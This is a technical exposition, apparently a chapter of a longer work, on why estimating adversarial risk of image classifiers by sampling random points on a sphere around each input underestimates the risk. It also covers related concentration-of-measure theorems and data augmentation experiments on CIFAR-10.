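The earlier linear classifier, with weights (3, 4) and b = −3, has its boundary 0.1 from the input (0.5, 0.5). With ε = 0.2, a point on the circle of radius ε around this input flips the prediction if its direction is within 60 degrees of the shortest route to the boundary, because cos 60° = 0.1/0.2. These directions cover 120 of the 360 degrees, so the flip fraction is 1/3. A sample of 1,000 random points would contain about 333 flips on average, with a standard deviation of about 15. The input counts as 1 in the prediction-change risk but only about 1/3 in the sphere estimate.

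In the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, n was 1,000 and the l2 radii were 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. Neither paper gives a method for drawing the points. The pseudocode uses the standard Gaussian method.

### Why a scaled Gaussian gives a uniform direction

A regular grid on the sphere would need too many points in high dimensions. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) gives the example of a grid with spacing 0.01, which takes 100 points on a unit interval but 10^10 in a five-dimensional unit cube.

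Another method is to draw random points in a cube, discard those outside the ball that fits inside it, and rescale the rest to the right length. Schnabel and Janke (2022), in *A simple algorithm for uniform sampling on the surface of a hypersphere*, call this viable only in low dimensions. It keeps 79% of the points in two dimensions but only about one in 10^4390 in 3,072 dimensions. Keeping all the points would bias the directions towards the corners of the cube. A square reaches √2 times as far along its diagonals as along its axes, so diagonal directions would get twice as many points as directions along the axes.

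The method that Schnabel and Janke attribute to Muller avoids both problems. The density of a standard Gaussian vector z is

(2π)^(−d/2) exp(−‖z‖²/2),

which depends on z only through its length. A rotation Q doesn't change lengths, so Qz has the same distribution as z. The direction of Qz is the rotated direction of z, so the distribution of z/‖z‖ also stays the same under every rotation. A rotation can move any patch of the sphere onto any other patch of the same shape and size, so all such patches are equally likely to contain the point. The direction is therefore uniform. *Learning with Hyperspherical Uniformity* (2021) uses this argument, while *Random State Technology* (2020) reaches the same result by writing the density in spherical coordinates.

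Schnabel and Janke also give a method that avoids logarithms and is faster than Muller's in fewer than about 100,000 dimensions. The speedup hardly matters here, because classifying a point takes far longer than drawing it.

A high-dimensional Gaussian vector lies close to a sphere even without scaling. If each of its d coordinates has standard deviation σ, its squared length has mean σ²d and standard deviation σ²√(2d). Its length is close to σ√d, with a standard deviation of about σ/√2. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009, the length is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.0064, which is 1.3%. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses this fact to connect Gaussian noise with uniform noise on a sphere. For images, the two kinds of noise are almost the same when σ√d equals the radius, although Eghbal-zadeh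 and colleagues contrast their uniform noise with the Gaussian noise in earlier measures.

### What changes for the l-infinity norm

The l-infinity sphere is the surface of a cube, with two faces for each coordinate. One can draw a uniform point by picking a coordinate and a sign at random, setting that coordinate's change to +ε or −ε, and drawing every other change uniformly between −ε and ε. Scaling a Gaussian vector until its largest absolute entry equals ε gives a point on the surface, but not a uniform one. The largest absolute value among 3,072 Gaussian entries is typically about 3.7 standard deviations, so scaling leaves most of the others close to zero. At ε = 8/255, the scaled Gaussian has a Euclidean length of about 0.47, compared with 1.00 for a uniform point.

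Points inside the l-infinity ball are easier to draw because their coordinates are independent, as *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Frame Representation* (2009) notes. With 3,072 coordinates, there is a 95% chance that at least one changes by more than 0.999ε, so points from the ball and points from its surface are nearly interchangeable.

*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* also includes l-infinity results. Its formula for the l-infinity sphere requires the largest coordinate to equal ε but omits the absolute values, so it would allow large negative changes. This is presumably a misprint.

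The l-infinity estimate may add less information than a second norm usually does. Han and colleagues show that in high dimensions, independent noise from almost any distribution affects a linear classifier as Gaussian noise would, as long as a few weights don't dominate. If a network is roughly linear near an image, the l-infinity estimate at 8/255 should therefore be close to the l2 estimate at 1.0. The worst case is very different, because an attacker can choose a corner of the cube, at a Euclidean distance of 1.74 from the image.

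### Why the sphere and not the ball

Prediction-change risk concerns the whole ball, but the procedure samples only its surface. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues justify this by noting that nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. The volume of a ball of radius r in d dimensions is proportional to r^d, so the share more than 1% of the radius below the surface is 0.99^d. For d = 3,072, this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

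Sampling from the ball instead of the sphere would give nearly the same average. *Circumspheres of sets of n+1 random points* (2018) describes the usual method, which multiplies a uniform direction by U^(1/d), where U is a random number between 0 and 1. This needs only one more random number per point than sampling from the sphere. For d = 3,072, half of the factors U^(1/d) are above 0.9997, so the points are mostly very close to the sphere.

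The concentration argument justifies replacing an average over the ball with an average over the sphere. Both papers also state that the estimate is approximately equal to the prediction-change risk when the dimension and the number of test inputs are large enough. That doesn't follow, because concentration describes where random points land, while the risk is a worst-case measure that counts a prediction change even in a region of negligible volume. If the prediction changes only in a small pocket halfway between the input and the sphere, the input is a prediction-change failure, but no number of points on the sphere will reveal it. This can't happen with a linear classifier, since the region beyond a flat boundary always extends to the sphere, but a network's regions can have any shape.

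More test inputs don't help either, because in any dimension the estimate approaches the average flip fraction, E[p(X)], as the number of inputs s grows. This average equals the prediction-change risk only if almost every input has a flip fraction of exactly 1 or has no flip anywhere in its ball. For ordinary classifiers, the difference can be very large.

### Precision and cost

As an estimate of the average flip fraction, S(ε) is sound. For a given input x, the number of flips follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p(x). If the test inputs are independent draws from the data, then

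E[S] = E[p(X)],

Var[S] = (1/s) × ( Var[p(X)] + E[p(X)(1 − p(X))]/n ).

The term Var[p(X)] comes from differences between inputs and doesn't shrink as n grows. The other term is noise from using a finite number of points around each input.

Suppose 2% of inputs have a flip fraction of 0.4 and the rest have a flip fraction of 0, so the average is 0.008. With 10,000 test inputs, the standard deviation of the estimate depends on n as follows.

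| Points per input | Classifications | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.089 percentage points |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.056 |

In this example, a thousand times as much computation reduces the error by only about a third. If only the average matters, it is better to use more inputs and fewer points around each.

Estimating the flip fraction of an individual input requires a large n. If the true fraction is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 points contains no flips 37% of the time. The error does not depend on the dimension, but Han and colleagues found that estimates of this kind still needed around 10,000 samples per input to converge for small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

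When none of n random points flips the prediction, the flip fraction p still has an upper bound. The chance of seeing no flips is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. With 95% confidence, the flip fraction is at most about 3/n, or 0.3% for n = 1,000. This confidence level applies to each input separately. If all 10,000 test inputs had a flip fraction of 0.3%, about 500 of them would show no flips in 1,000 points each. A small bound does not rule out a successful attack.

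Exact calculation isn't a realistic alternative to random sampling. In *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) describe computing the share of correctly classified points in a ball as #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. They instead use random points to test whether the misclassified share is below a chosen tolerance, and stop sampling once they have enough points to decide.

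Their formula for the number of points uses p(1 − p) as the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome, but the correct value is √(p(1 − p)). For a tolerance of 1%, they aim to distinguish a share of 1% from one of 0.5% with a 0.1% chance of error either way. This takes about 11,000 points, but their formula gives about 900. The correct number is close to what Han and colleagues found in practice.

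With n = 1,000, a test set of 10,000 inputs requires 10 million classifications, plus one for each original input. Huang and colleagues report that a test with a tolerance of 0.1% on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network took 3.3 seconds on average. By their formula, such a test uses about 9,000 points, so 10 million classifications would take about an hour on their GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. A 100-step PGD attack on the same 10,000 images requires a million forward passes and a million backward passes, so the sphere estimate takes several times more computation. The 2020 experiments also covered 50,000 original and 50,000 augmented training images, which brings the total to 110 million classifications for each model and radius.

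The sphere estimate is easy to run because the classifications are independent and can go through the network in large batches. Using the same inputs and random directions for two models makes the difference between their estimates more precise, because much of the variation between inputs cancels out.

### Keeping the points valid images

Adding noise to an image can push some pixel values below 0 or above 1. Clipping them to this range gives a valid image but makes the change smaller, so the point is no longer on the sphere.

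The effect of clipping depends on how many values are already at the limits. If a value is 0, half of the random changes to it are negative, and clipping removes them. If a share q of the values is at 0 or 1 and the rest are far from both limits, clipping multiplies the expected squared length of the change by 1 − q/2. In a handwritten digit with 80% of its pixels black, this shrinks a change of length 1.5 to about 1.16. The noise also stops being symmetric, because black pixels can only get brighter. Rescaling the clipped change to length ε would push some values out of range again.

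Without clipping, the count can include prediction changes at points that are not images. Neither paper states whether it uses clipping. For most photographs and small radii the difference should be minor, but it makes results on MNIST hard to compare.

Saving a point as an ordinary image file also rounds its pixel values to whole grey levels. At a radius of 0.1, which Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues use in their main experiments, the typical change to a CIFAR-10 pixel value is 0.46 grey levels, so about 72% of the values would round back to their originals.

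### Two numbers from the same samples

Let p̂ᵢ be the observed share of flips around input i. The pseudocode returns

mean flip fraction = (1/s) Σᵢ p̂ᵢ,

any-flip share = (1/s) Σᵢ 1[p̂ᵢ > 0].

If the points are on the sphere, then on any set of test inputs

mean flip fraction ≤ any-flip share ≤ prediction-change risk.

The left-hand inequality holds for each input, and therefore for the average over inputs. If p̂ᵢ is zero, both sides are zero for that input, and if it is positive, the right side is 1 and p̂ᵢ is at most 1. The right-hand inequality holds because a random change that flips the prediction is itself an allowed change, so the any-flip share counts only true failures. The prediction-change risk here is the share of failures among the inputs tested, so the choice of inputs adds no sampling error.

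Suppose five inputs have 0, 0, 0, 2 and 400 flips among 1,000 points each. The mean flip fraction is about 8%, and the share of inputs with at least one flip is 40%. The input with two flips adds almost nothing to the mean, although it is just as much a failure as the one with 400.

The any-flip share is thus always at least as tight a lower bound on the risk as the published measure, and it uses the same classifications. The earlier inequality between the risks makes it a lower bound on corrupted-instance risk too, so an evaluator can include it when combining attacks image by image.

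One disadvantage of the any-flip share is that it depends on n, the number of points. Adding points can only raise it, so two models can be compared fairly only if both use the same n. The mean flip fraction has the same expected value for every n.

As the number of points grows, the any-flip share approaches the share of inputs with a flip anywhere on the sphere, apart from exact ties between labels. Huang and colleagues showed that if a continuous network gives one label a clear lead at some point, all sufficiently close points get the same label. A flip on the sphere is therefore surrounded by a patch of flips, which random points will eventually hit, though this may take far more points than is feasible.

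*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* plots the distribution of flip fractions over inputs at a radius of 1, which is more informative than the mean alone, but it still uses the mean as its summary figure.

### The Laplacian analogy

*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* also interprets the count as an estimate of a Laplacian. The Laplacian of a smooth function g is the sum of its second derivatives, one for each coordinate. It measures how far the average of g over a small sphere differs from its value at the centre:

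Δg(x) = lim (2d/ε²) × (average of g over the sphere of radius ε around x − g(x)), as ε goes to 0.

For example, if g(x) = ‖x‖² and the centre is the origin, the average over the sphere is ε² and the value at the centre is 0. The formula gives 2d, the sum of d second derivatives that each equal 2.

For a classifier f and a fixed input x, let g(y) equal 1 if f(y) ≠ f(x) and 0 otherwise. Then g(x) = 0, and the average of g over the sphere is the flip fraction p(x). The count estimates the average of g over the sphere minus its value at the centre x, so the analogy describes its form correctly.

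The analogy fails in the limit as ε goes to zero. If x is not on the decision boundary, it has a positive margin m(x), and the flip fraction is exactly zero for every ε below m(x). The Laplacian of g at x is therefore zero however far away the boundary is, so it carries no information about robustness at x. If x is on a flat boundary, the flip fraction stays at 1/2 as ε shrinks, and multiplying it by 2d/ε² gives infinity. The count is informative only because ε is not small compared with the margins of some inputs.

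The 2020 paper uses the Laplacian to support a comparison with mechanical stress, in which adversarial points deform the decision surface. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues dropped both in 2024, but the new name, roughness, is also misleading. The count depends on how much of each sphere lies across the boundary, which is affected by the boundary's distance as well as its shape. In the example with weights (3, 4), the boundary is a straight line and the flip fraction is 1/3. A very jagged boundary that no sphere around a test input reaches would give a count of zero.

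## Why random points can miss a high adversarial risk

For a classifier with a flat decision boundary, a high dimension makes the sphere estimate a worse approximation of the prediction-change risk. If the inputs keep the same margins while the dimension grows, the estimate falls towards zero and the risk stays the same, even if it is 100%. Yet the claim that the estimate approximates this risk, made in *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* and again in 2024, relies on a high dimension.

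### The step that fails

Because a high-dimensional ball's volume is concentrated near its surface, the average over the sphere approximates the average over the ball, but not the worst case in the ball. High dimension widens the gap between the average and the worst case. If north is the direction from the input to the nearest boundary point, the share of the sphere's surface within 3.1 degrees of the equator is 5.4% in three dimensions and 99.7% in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Almost every random change to such an image is therefore nearly at right angles to the direction in which the smallest change would flip the prediction.

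### The flip fraction near a flat boundary

Suppose the boundary is flat and the input has margin a. A change flips the prediction only if it moves the input more than a towards the boundary. To draw a random change of length ε, we scale a Gaussian vector z to that length, so the movement towards the boundary is εz₁/‖z‖, where z₁ is a single standard normal number. In high dimensions ‖z‖ is close to √d. The prediction therefore flips when z₁ exceeds √d a/ε, and

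flip fraction ≈ 1 − Φ(√d a / ε),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t.

For CIFAR-10 images and the usual radius of 0.5, √d/ε is about 111. The table applies the formula to four inputs with different margins.

| Margin | Flip fraction | Expected flips in 1,000 points | Counts towards prediction-change risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13% | 134 | in full |
| 0.02 | 1.3% | 13 | in full |
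| 0.03 | 0.04% | 0.4 | in full |
| 0.1 | less than 10⁻²⁸ | 0 | in full |

If these four inputs were the whole test set, the prediction-change risk would be 100%, but the sphere estimate would be about 3.7%. The share of inputs with at least one flip would be closer to the true risk, at 50% or 75%, depending on whether the 1,000 points around the third input include a flip. No feasible number of random points would find a flip around the fourth input, although its margin is only a fifth of the budget.

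The formula is an approximation for high dimensions, but Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a bound that holds in any dimension. For points drawn from the ball of radius ε around an input with margin a, the chance of a flip is at most

½ (1 − a²/ε²)^(d/2).

For a margin of 0.1, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. It falls exponentially as d grows, so a higher dimension cannot make the approximation accurate.

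As the margin shrinks to zero, the flip fraction beside a flat boundary rises towards 1/2, but it can't exceed 1/2 because at least half of the sphere is always on the input's own side. So for a linear classifier with two labels, the expected sphere estimate is at most half of the prediction-change risk, whatever the dimension or the number of test inputs.

### Which margins random points can detect

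The flip fraction depends on the margin a only through √d a/ε. Random points at radius ε therefore detect margins of order ε/√d. For CIFAR-10 and a radius of 0.5, this is about 0.009.

Sampling more random points only slowly increases the largest margin at which they can find an error. With 1,000 points around an input, we can expect at least one to change the prediction if the margin is below about 0.028. This limit rises to 0.043 with a million points and 0.054 with a billion. Siedel's ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a mean distance to an error of 0.146, so for a typical image, the margin of such a network is far too large for random points at the usual radius to find an error.

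Random points on a larger sphere are more likely to flip the prediction, but they test a larger perturbation budget. At a margin of 0.5, the radius would have to be about 9 to expect one flip in 1,000 points. That is a root-mean-square change of 41 grey levels per pixel value, which is heavy visible noise.

The formula also gives the error for a whole test set. Suppose half of the inputs have margins spread evenly between 0 and ε, and the other half have larger margins. The prediction-change risk is then 50%. Averaging the flip fraction over these margins gives a sphere estimate that is smaller by a factor of √(2πd). For CIFAR-10 this factor is about 139, so the estimate is 0.36%, which is roughly the prediction-change risk at a radius of 0.0036 instead of 0.5.

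The size of the error depends on how the margins are distributed, so we can't correct the estimate by always multiplying it by 139. The estimate can even rank two classifiers in the wrong order. Suppose one classifier has a margin of 0.005 on 2% of inputs and 1.0 on the rest, while another has a margin of 0.1 on every input. At a radius of 0.5, the first has a risk of 2% and a sphere estimate of about 0.6%, while the second has a risk of 100% and a sphere estimate of almost zero.

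The underlying result is older than the sphere estimate. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, also drew random points on a sphere around each input, but they measured how large the sphere could be before more than a small fixed share of the points changed the classifier's prediction. For linear classifiers, they proved that this radius is larger than the distance to the boundary by a factor proportional to √d. They offered this as an explanation for what Szegedy and colleagues had seen on MNIST, where noise had almost no effect but adversarial changes of the same size caused misclassification.

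### Curved boundaries

Neural networks have curved boundaries, which can raise or lower the flip fraction. Suppose an input has a margin of 0.03 and the boundary curves like the surface of a ball of radius 10. The direction from the input to a random point at distance 0.5 is almost perpendicular to the shortest path to the boundary, and at that distance to the side, the boundary has moved by 0.5²/(2 × 10) = 0.0125. If the boundary bends towards the input, the effective margin is 0.0175 and the flip fraction rises from 0.04% to 2.6%. If it bends away, the effective margin is 0.0425 and the flip fraction drops to about one in a million.

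Two boundaries with the same margin can therefore produce flip fractions that differ by a factor of 20,000. For this radius and dimension, the flat formula is reliable only when the radius of curvature is much larger than about 14. The flip fraction depends on the curvature averaged over all sideways directions, so a boundary that bends sharply in a handful of the 3,072 directions and is flat in the others still behaves much like a flat one.

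Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a version of the √d rule for curved boundaries. They measure how far one has to move along a random direction, forwards or backwards, to change the prediction. For a flat boundary, this distance is √d times the margin, up to constants. For example, a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 0.1 has a median distance of about 8.2.

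An attacker can also search inside a random subspace, meaning all combinations of m random directions. In d dimensions, the distance needed to flip the label falls to about √(d/m) times the margin, because the subspace captures more of the shortest route than a single random direction does. An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times the margin. On a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 0.05, a search over 31 random directions can find a flip at a distance of about 0.5. Only about one in 67 million random points on the sphere of radius 0.5 would flip the label. Most of an attack's advantage comes from searching, even in a small, randomly chosen part of the space.

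For curved boundaries, the theorem needs an upper limit on the curvature, which Fawzi and colleagues measure by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. For a single random direction, a margin of 0.1 and 3,072 dimensions, these balls must have a radius of at least 1,536, and the theorem's constants raise this minimum further. By comparison, the space of all CIFAR-10 images is a cube whose longest diagonal is 55. No one could verify such a condition for a real network. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and Fawzi and colleagues report that the estimates closely matched the behaviour of several trained deep networks. The case for applying the √d rule to networks rests on measurements like these.

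### What errors in noise reveal about the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the flat-boundary formula in reverse. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of a correctly classified image, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If the boundary is flat, the distance to the nearest error is

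distance = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and is negative when μ is below 1/2.

For example, a linear classifier with a 1% error rate in noise of σ = 0.1 has its nearest error at a distance of 0.23, whatever the dimension. The dimension affects only the length of the noise, which is typically 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image. For the CIFAR-10 image, the nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer to the original image than the misclassified noisy images are.

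Ford and colleagues tested whether networks behave this way on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave an error rate of 1%, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line that the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. They concluded that adversarial examples are no closer than expected, given how often networks fail in noise.

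In one example, with noise of σ = 0.08 added to an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance, so the rate of "miniature poodle" errors in noise did not show how close other errors were.

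These results are consistent with the case against the sphere estimate. Ford's method adjusts the noise for each image until errors appear, then converts the error rate into a distance. With a margin of 0.1, the noise must have a typical length of 2.4 to produce a 1% error rate, which is nearly five times the usual radius. The sphere estimate keeps the radius at the budget, where there are usually no errors, and treats the error rate itself as the risk.

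Ford and colleagues also give a bound that assumes nothing about the boundary's shape. It follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how quickly a set grows when we include all points near it. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image are errors, at least half of the copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23 for every classifier. The median distance to an error is largest when the boundary is flat. The theorem doesn't limit the distance from the original image to the nearest error, though.

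### Networks that withstand noise but not attacks

Sutton and colleagues tested attacks and noise on the same images. They split CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a German traffic sign dataset into pairs of classes and trained a small convolutional network on each pair. They also used two pretrained ImageNet networks. The attack computed the gradient once and tried 256 step lengths up to 5 in that direction. For each image where the attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random points from balls whose radii were multiples of the shortest successful step.

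The table gives results on test images. The first three rows show medians over several pairs of classes. The noise columns give the share of successfully attacked images for which at least one of the 2,000 points changed the prediction.

| Data | Correct on unaltered images | Attack succeeds | Noise, 2 × attack | Noise, 5 × attack | Noise, 10 × attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pairs | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
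| Fashion-MNIST pairs | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic sign pairs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | n/a | n/a | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | n/a | n/a | 1.4% |

Even counting every image where at least one random point changed the predicted class, random noise with twice the l2 norm of a successful attack caused failures on fewer than 0.4% of the images known to be vulnerable.

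The attack allowed step lengths of up to 5, ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, so its success rates do not measure risk at the usual radius. The average successful step length was between 0.35 and 1.47, depending on the pair of classes.

In some rows, the flat formula predicts even fewer failures than this. For a CIFAR-10 image and noise ten times the margin, it gives a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that 2,000 points include a flip, yet 40.6% of the images had one. This is probably because a single gradient direction overstates the margin. If the true margins were about 60% of the attack lengths, the formula would predict the observed share. Boundaries that bend towards the images would have the same effect.

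Sutton and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images and found that this barely reduced their vulnerability and made them much less accurate. But Ford and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise increased the average distance to the nearest error. The two findings are compatible because, under Sutton's measure, an image is vulnerable if a step of any length up to 5 causes an error. Increasing the distance from 0.2 to 0.6 would not change the result.

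Their theory explains how a classifier can be accurate, stable in noise and easy to attack all at once. Each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1, the centres are 2c apart, and a flat boundary runs halfway between them. The balls overlap heavily when c is small, but in high dimensions almost none of the data are in the overlap. Take c = 0.05, data spread evenly over each ball, and 10,000 dimensions. Their theorems then give the following:

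- The classifier mislabels at most 2 inputs in a million.
- All but about 2 inputs in a million are within 0.1 of a wrong prediction.
- A random change drawn from a ball of radius 0.1 leads to a wrong prediction for at most 3 in 100,000 combinations of input and change.

They extend these results to boundaries that are warped versions of a plane, as long as the warping has a limited slope.

In one variant, each class fills half a ball, and the flat faces of the two halves touch. In high dimensions, the inputs concentrate near these faces, at distances of order 1/√d from the boundary. Random points can detect margins this small, so the chance of a flip no longer goes to zero as the dimension grows. For a radius of 0.5, it settles near 15%. Random sampling can therefore miss a classifier's weakness when there is a gap between typical inputs and the boundary, but a classifier without such a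 gap would fail visibly in noise.

### Spheres on which the data lie

Several well-known theorems about adversarial examples also involve spheres, which are easy to confuse with those of the sphere estimate. The sphere estimate uses a small sphere around each input, and the points on it are altered inputs. In the theorems, the data themselves are spread over one large sphere or some other simple shape, and a random point on it is an ordinary, unaltered input. The theorems depend entirely on where the data lie, but the flat-boundary calculation makes no assumption about this.

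Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem with two classes in 500 dimensions. Inputs in one class lie on a sphere of radius 1 and those in the other on a sphere of radius 1.3, both centred at the origin. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. By the 3/n rule, its error rate is at most about 1.5 in 10 million.

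They then ran PGD, projecting each step back onto the data sphere so that every altered point was still a valid input with the same true label. It found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

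The cause is easier to see in a simpler network whose boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 axes. This network is perfect only if each of its 500 coefficients is within a known range. After training on a million points, at least 325 of the coefficients were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹ or lower. The wrong coefficients cancel out at a random point because it averages over all the axes, whereas an attacker moves along the worst axis.

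Gilmer and colleagues proved that for data on a sphere in n dimensions, an error rate of μ limits the average distance to the nearest error to about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which implies that, for a given error rate, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a single cap around a pole. In high dimensions, even a cap that covers a small fraction of the sphere extends almost to the equator, where nearly all the points are. In 500 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in 10 million. Networks of three different designs came close to this limit, so they can become more robust on this problem only by making far fewer errors.

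Diochnos and colleagues proved a similar result for random strings of n bits, using the error-region definition. For any classifier that is wrong on 1% of strings, changing about 1.17√n bits raises its adversarial risk to 50%, and changing about 2.34√n bits raises it to 99%. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is 117 and 234 bits.

The constant comes from the number of ones in a random string, which has a standard deviation of √n/2. The hardest error region to reach consists of the strings with the fewest ones. If it holds 1% of all strings, its edge is 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.17√n ones, below the average. Half of all strings have no more ones than the average, so an attacker can move them into the region by changing at most 1.17√n bits.

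Mahloujifar and colleagues extended such results to any data distribution with concentration of measure, the property that nearly all of the data lie close to any set containing at least half of them. If the error region contains a fixed share of the data, say 1%, this property implies that at least half of the data lie near it. Applying the property again to that half shows that nearly all of the data lie near the error region. Spheres, Gaussian distributions, strings of random bits and many other standard examples have this property, although the general proof gives worse constants than the specialised ones.

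These theorems explain how a classifier can have a tiny error rate and a high adversarial risk, but it is unclear whether they apply to photographs. Diochnos and colleagues say that their bounds, like the others proved at the time, do not cover distributions of images or voices. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST. They built an artificial error region that contains 1% of the digits but is at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance from the digits to its error region was only 1.3. So the geometry of the digits does not force a classifier with that error rate to be as fragile as the network.

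### The reply that real data fill very little space

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, observe that people classify photographs well despite small changes, so a robust classifier for photographs seems to exist. They ask what the existence of such a classifier implies about the data.

Their answer uses the word "concentrated" in a different sense. They call a distribution concentrated if nearly all of its probability lies in a set of tiny volume, at most a constant times e^(−nε), where n is the dimension and ε is the budget. The data in the earlier theorems are instead spread widely over a large space.

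They prove that if a classifier has low corrupted-instance risk, the inputs of at least one class must be concentrated in this sense. The proof relies on the same fact that motivated the sphere estimate, which is that in high dimensions, removing an outer layer of thickness ε from a region removes almost all of its volume. The inputs on which a classifier is safe lie at least ε inside the region for their label, so they are confined to the small volume that remains.

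Concentration alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes might occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues show that one does exist if the classes occupy small sets that remain almost separate when each is enlarged by 2ε. The classifier can then give every point within ε of a class's set that class's label.

A classifier can be robust on a sphere even in a case where earlier theorems seemed to rule out robustness. In one example, the first class lies within a distance of 0.1 of a fixed point, concentrated so that all distances from 0 to 0.1 are equally likely. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A hyperplane separates the classes without error, and a change of size 0.01 can move only a tenth of the first class across it. Almost all of the second class is near the equator, too far from the hyperplane for such a change to move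 it across. The earlier bound gives no information here because it depends on the highest density of the first class, which is infinite.

The theorems on both sides are mathematically correct but make different assumptions about the data. Which assumption fits photographs is an empirical question, and Pal and colleagues offer indirect evidence from human performance and from the existence of networks with proven robustness on standard image datasets. They also note that the concentration their theorem implies can be slight. If 95% of the pictures show dogs, a classifier that always answers "dog" is robust whether the data are concentrated or not. Their theorem also gives no general method for finding a robust classifier when one exists.

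## Tests of the sphere estimate on models trained with data augmentation

The two papers that define the sphere estimate also compare it with risk under attack for image classifiers trained with data augmentation. In both, the networks that fail most often under attack tend to have the highest sphere estimates. The estimate may therefore help rank similar networks, but it is far too low to approximate their adversarial risk.

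### Data augmentation and Mixup

Data augmentation means training a network on altered copies of its training examples. For photographs, the classical alterations are small and random, such as mirroring, cropping, slight rotation or a change in brightness. They leave the subject recognisable, so the label stays the same. The extra variety usually lowers the error rate on new images.

Mixup blends two training images and their labels. It draws a random weight M between 0 and 1 and computes

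new image = (1 − M) × image A + M × image B,

new label = (1 − M) × label A + M × label B.

With M = 0.3, blending a frog image with a truck image gives a picture that is 70% frog and 30% truck at every pixel, and the network learns to assign 70% probability to "frog" and 30% to "truck". A label that spreads its weight over several classes is called a soft label. M is drawn from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to α. If α = 1, every value of M between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If α is small, M is usually close to 0 or 1, so most blends look almost like one of the original images.

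Data augmentation may not reduce adversarial risk, even if it works as intended. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* gives the example of a family of classifiers too simple to classify every input correctly. If an augmentation method adds many points around inputs that the best of these classifiers gets wrong, training will favour a different classifier that handles those points better. That classifier can have a higher error rate and a higher adversarial risk on the original data.

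### The 2020 experiments

For that 2020 paper, the team trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with one augmentation method at a time. They used classical augmentation, Mixup with α = 1, and images from two generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are image generators trained to fool a second network. Each training image had a set probability of being replaced by an augmented one. They varied this probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and trained three networks with different seeds for each setting.

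The experiments measured risk under attack with projected gradient descent at l2 radii of 0.25 and 0.5, using 10 and 100 steps. Classical augmentation gave the lowest ordinary error, 5.39% at a probability of 0.8. The GAN images hardly changed the error, and Mixup reduced it by less than classical augmentation did. But Mixup gave the highest risk under attack in all four l2 tests and in the l-infinity tests, so a method can make a classifier both more accurate and less robust.

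The differences between methods were clearest with 10 attack steps. With 100 steps they shrank, because every network was vulnerable. As the probability of classical augmentation rose, the risk increased under the 100-step l2 attacks but fell under the l-infinity attacks.

The team computed the sphere estimate only for augmentation probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, using 1,000 points around each image. On the test images, the estimates hardly differed between methods at a probability of 0.1. At higher probabilities, Mixup had the highest estimate, in line with its risk under attack.

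The estimate was much lower around the original training images than around the test images. The network fits the training images closely after many passes over them, so its predictions are more stable there. Computing the estimate on training images would therefore make the network look more robust on new images than it is.

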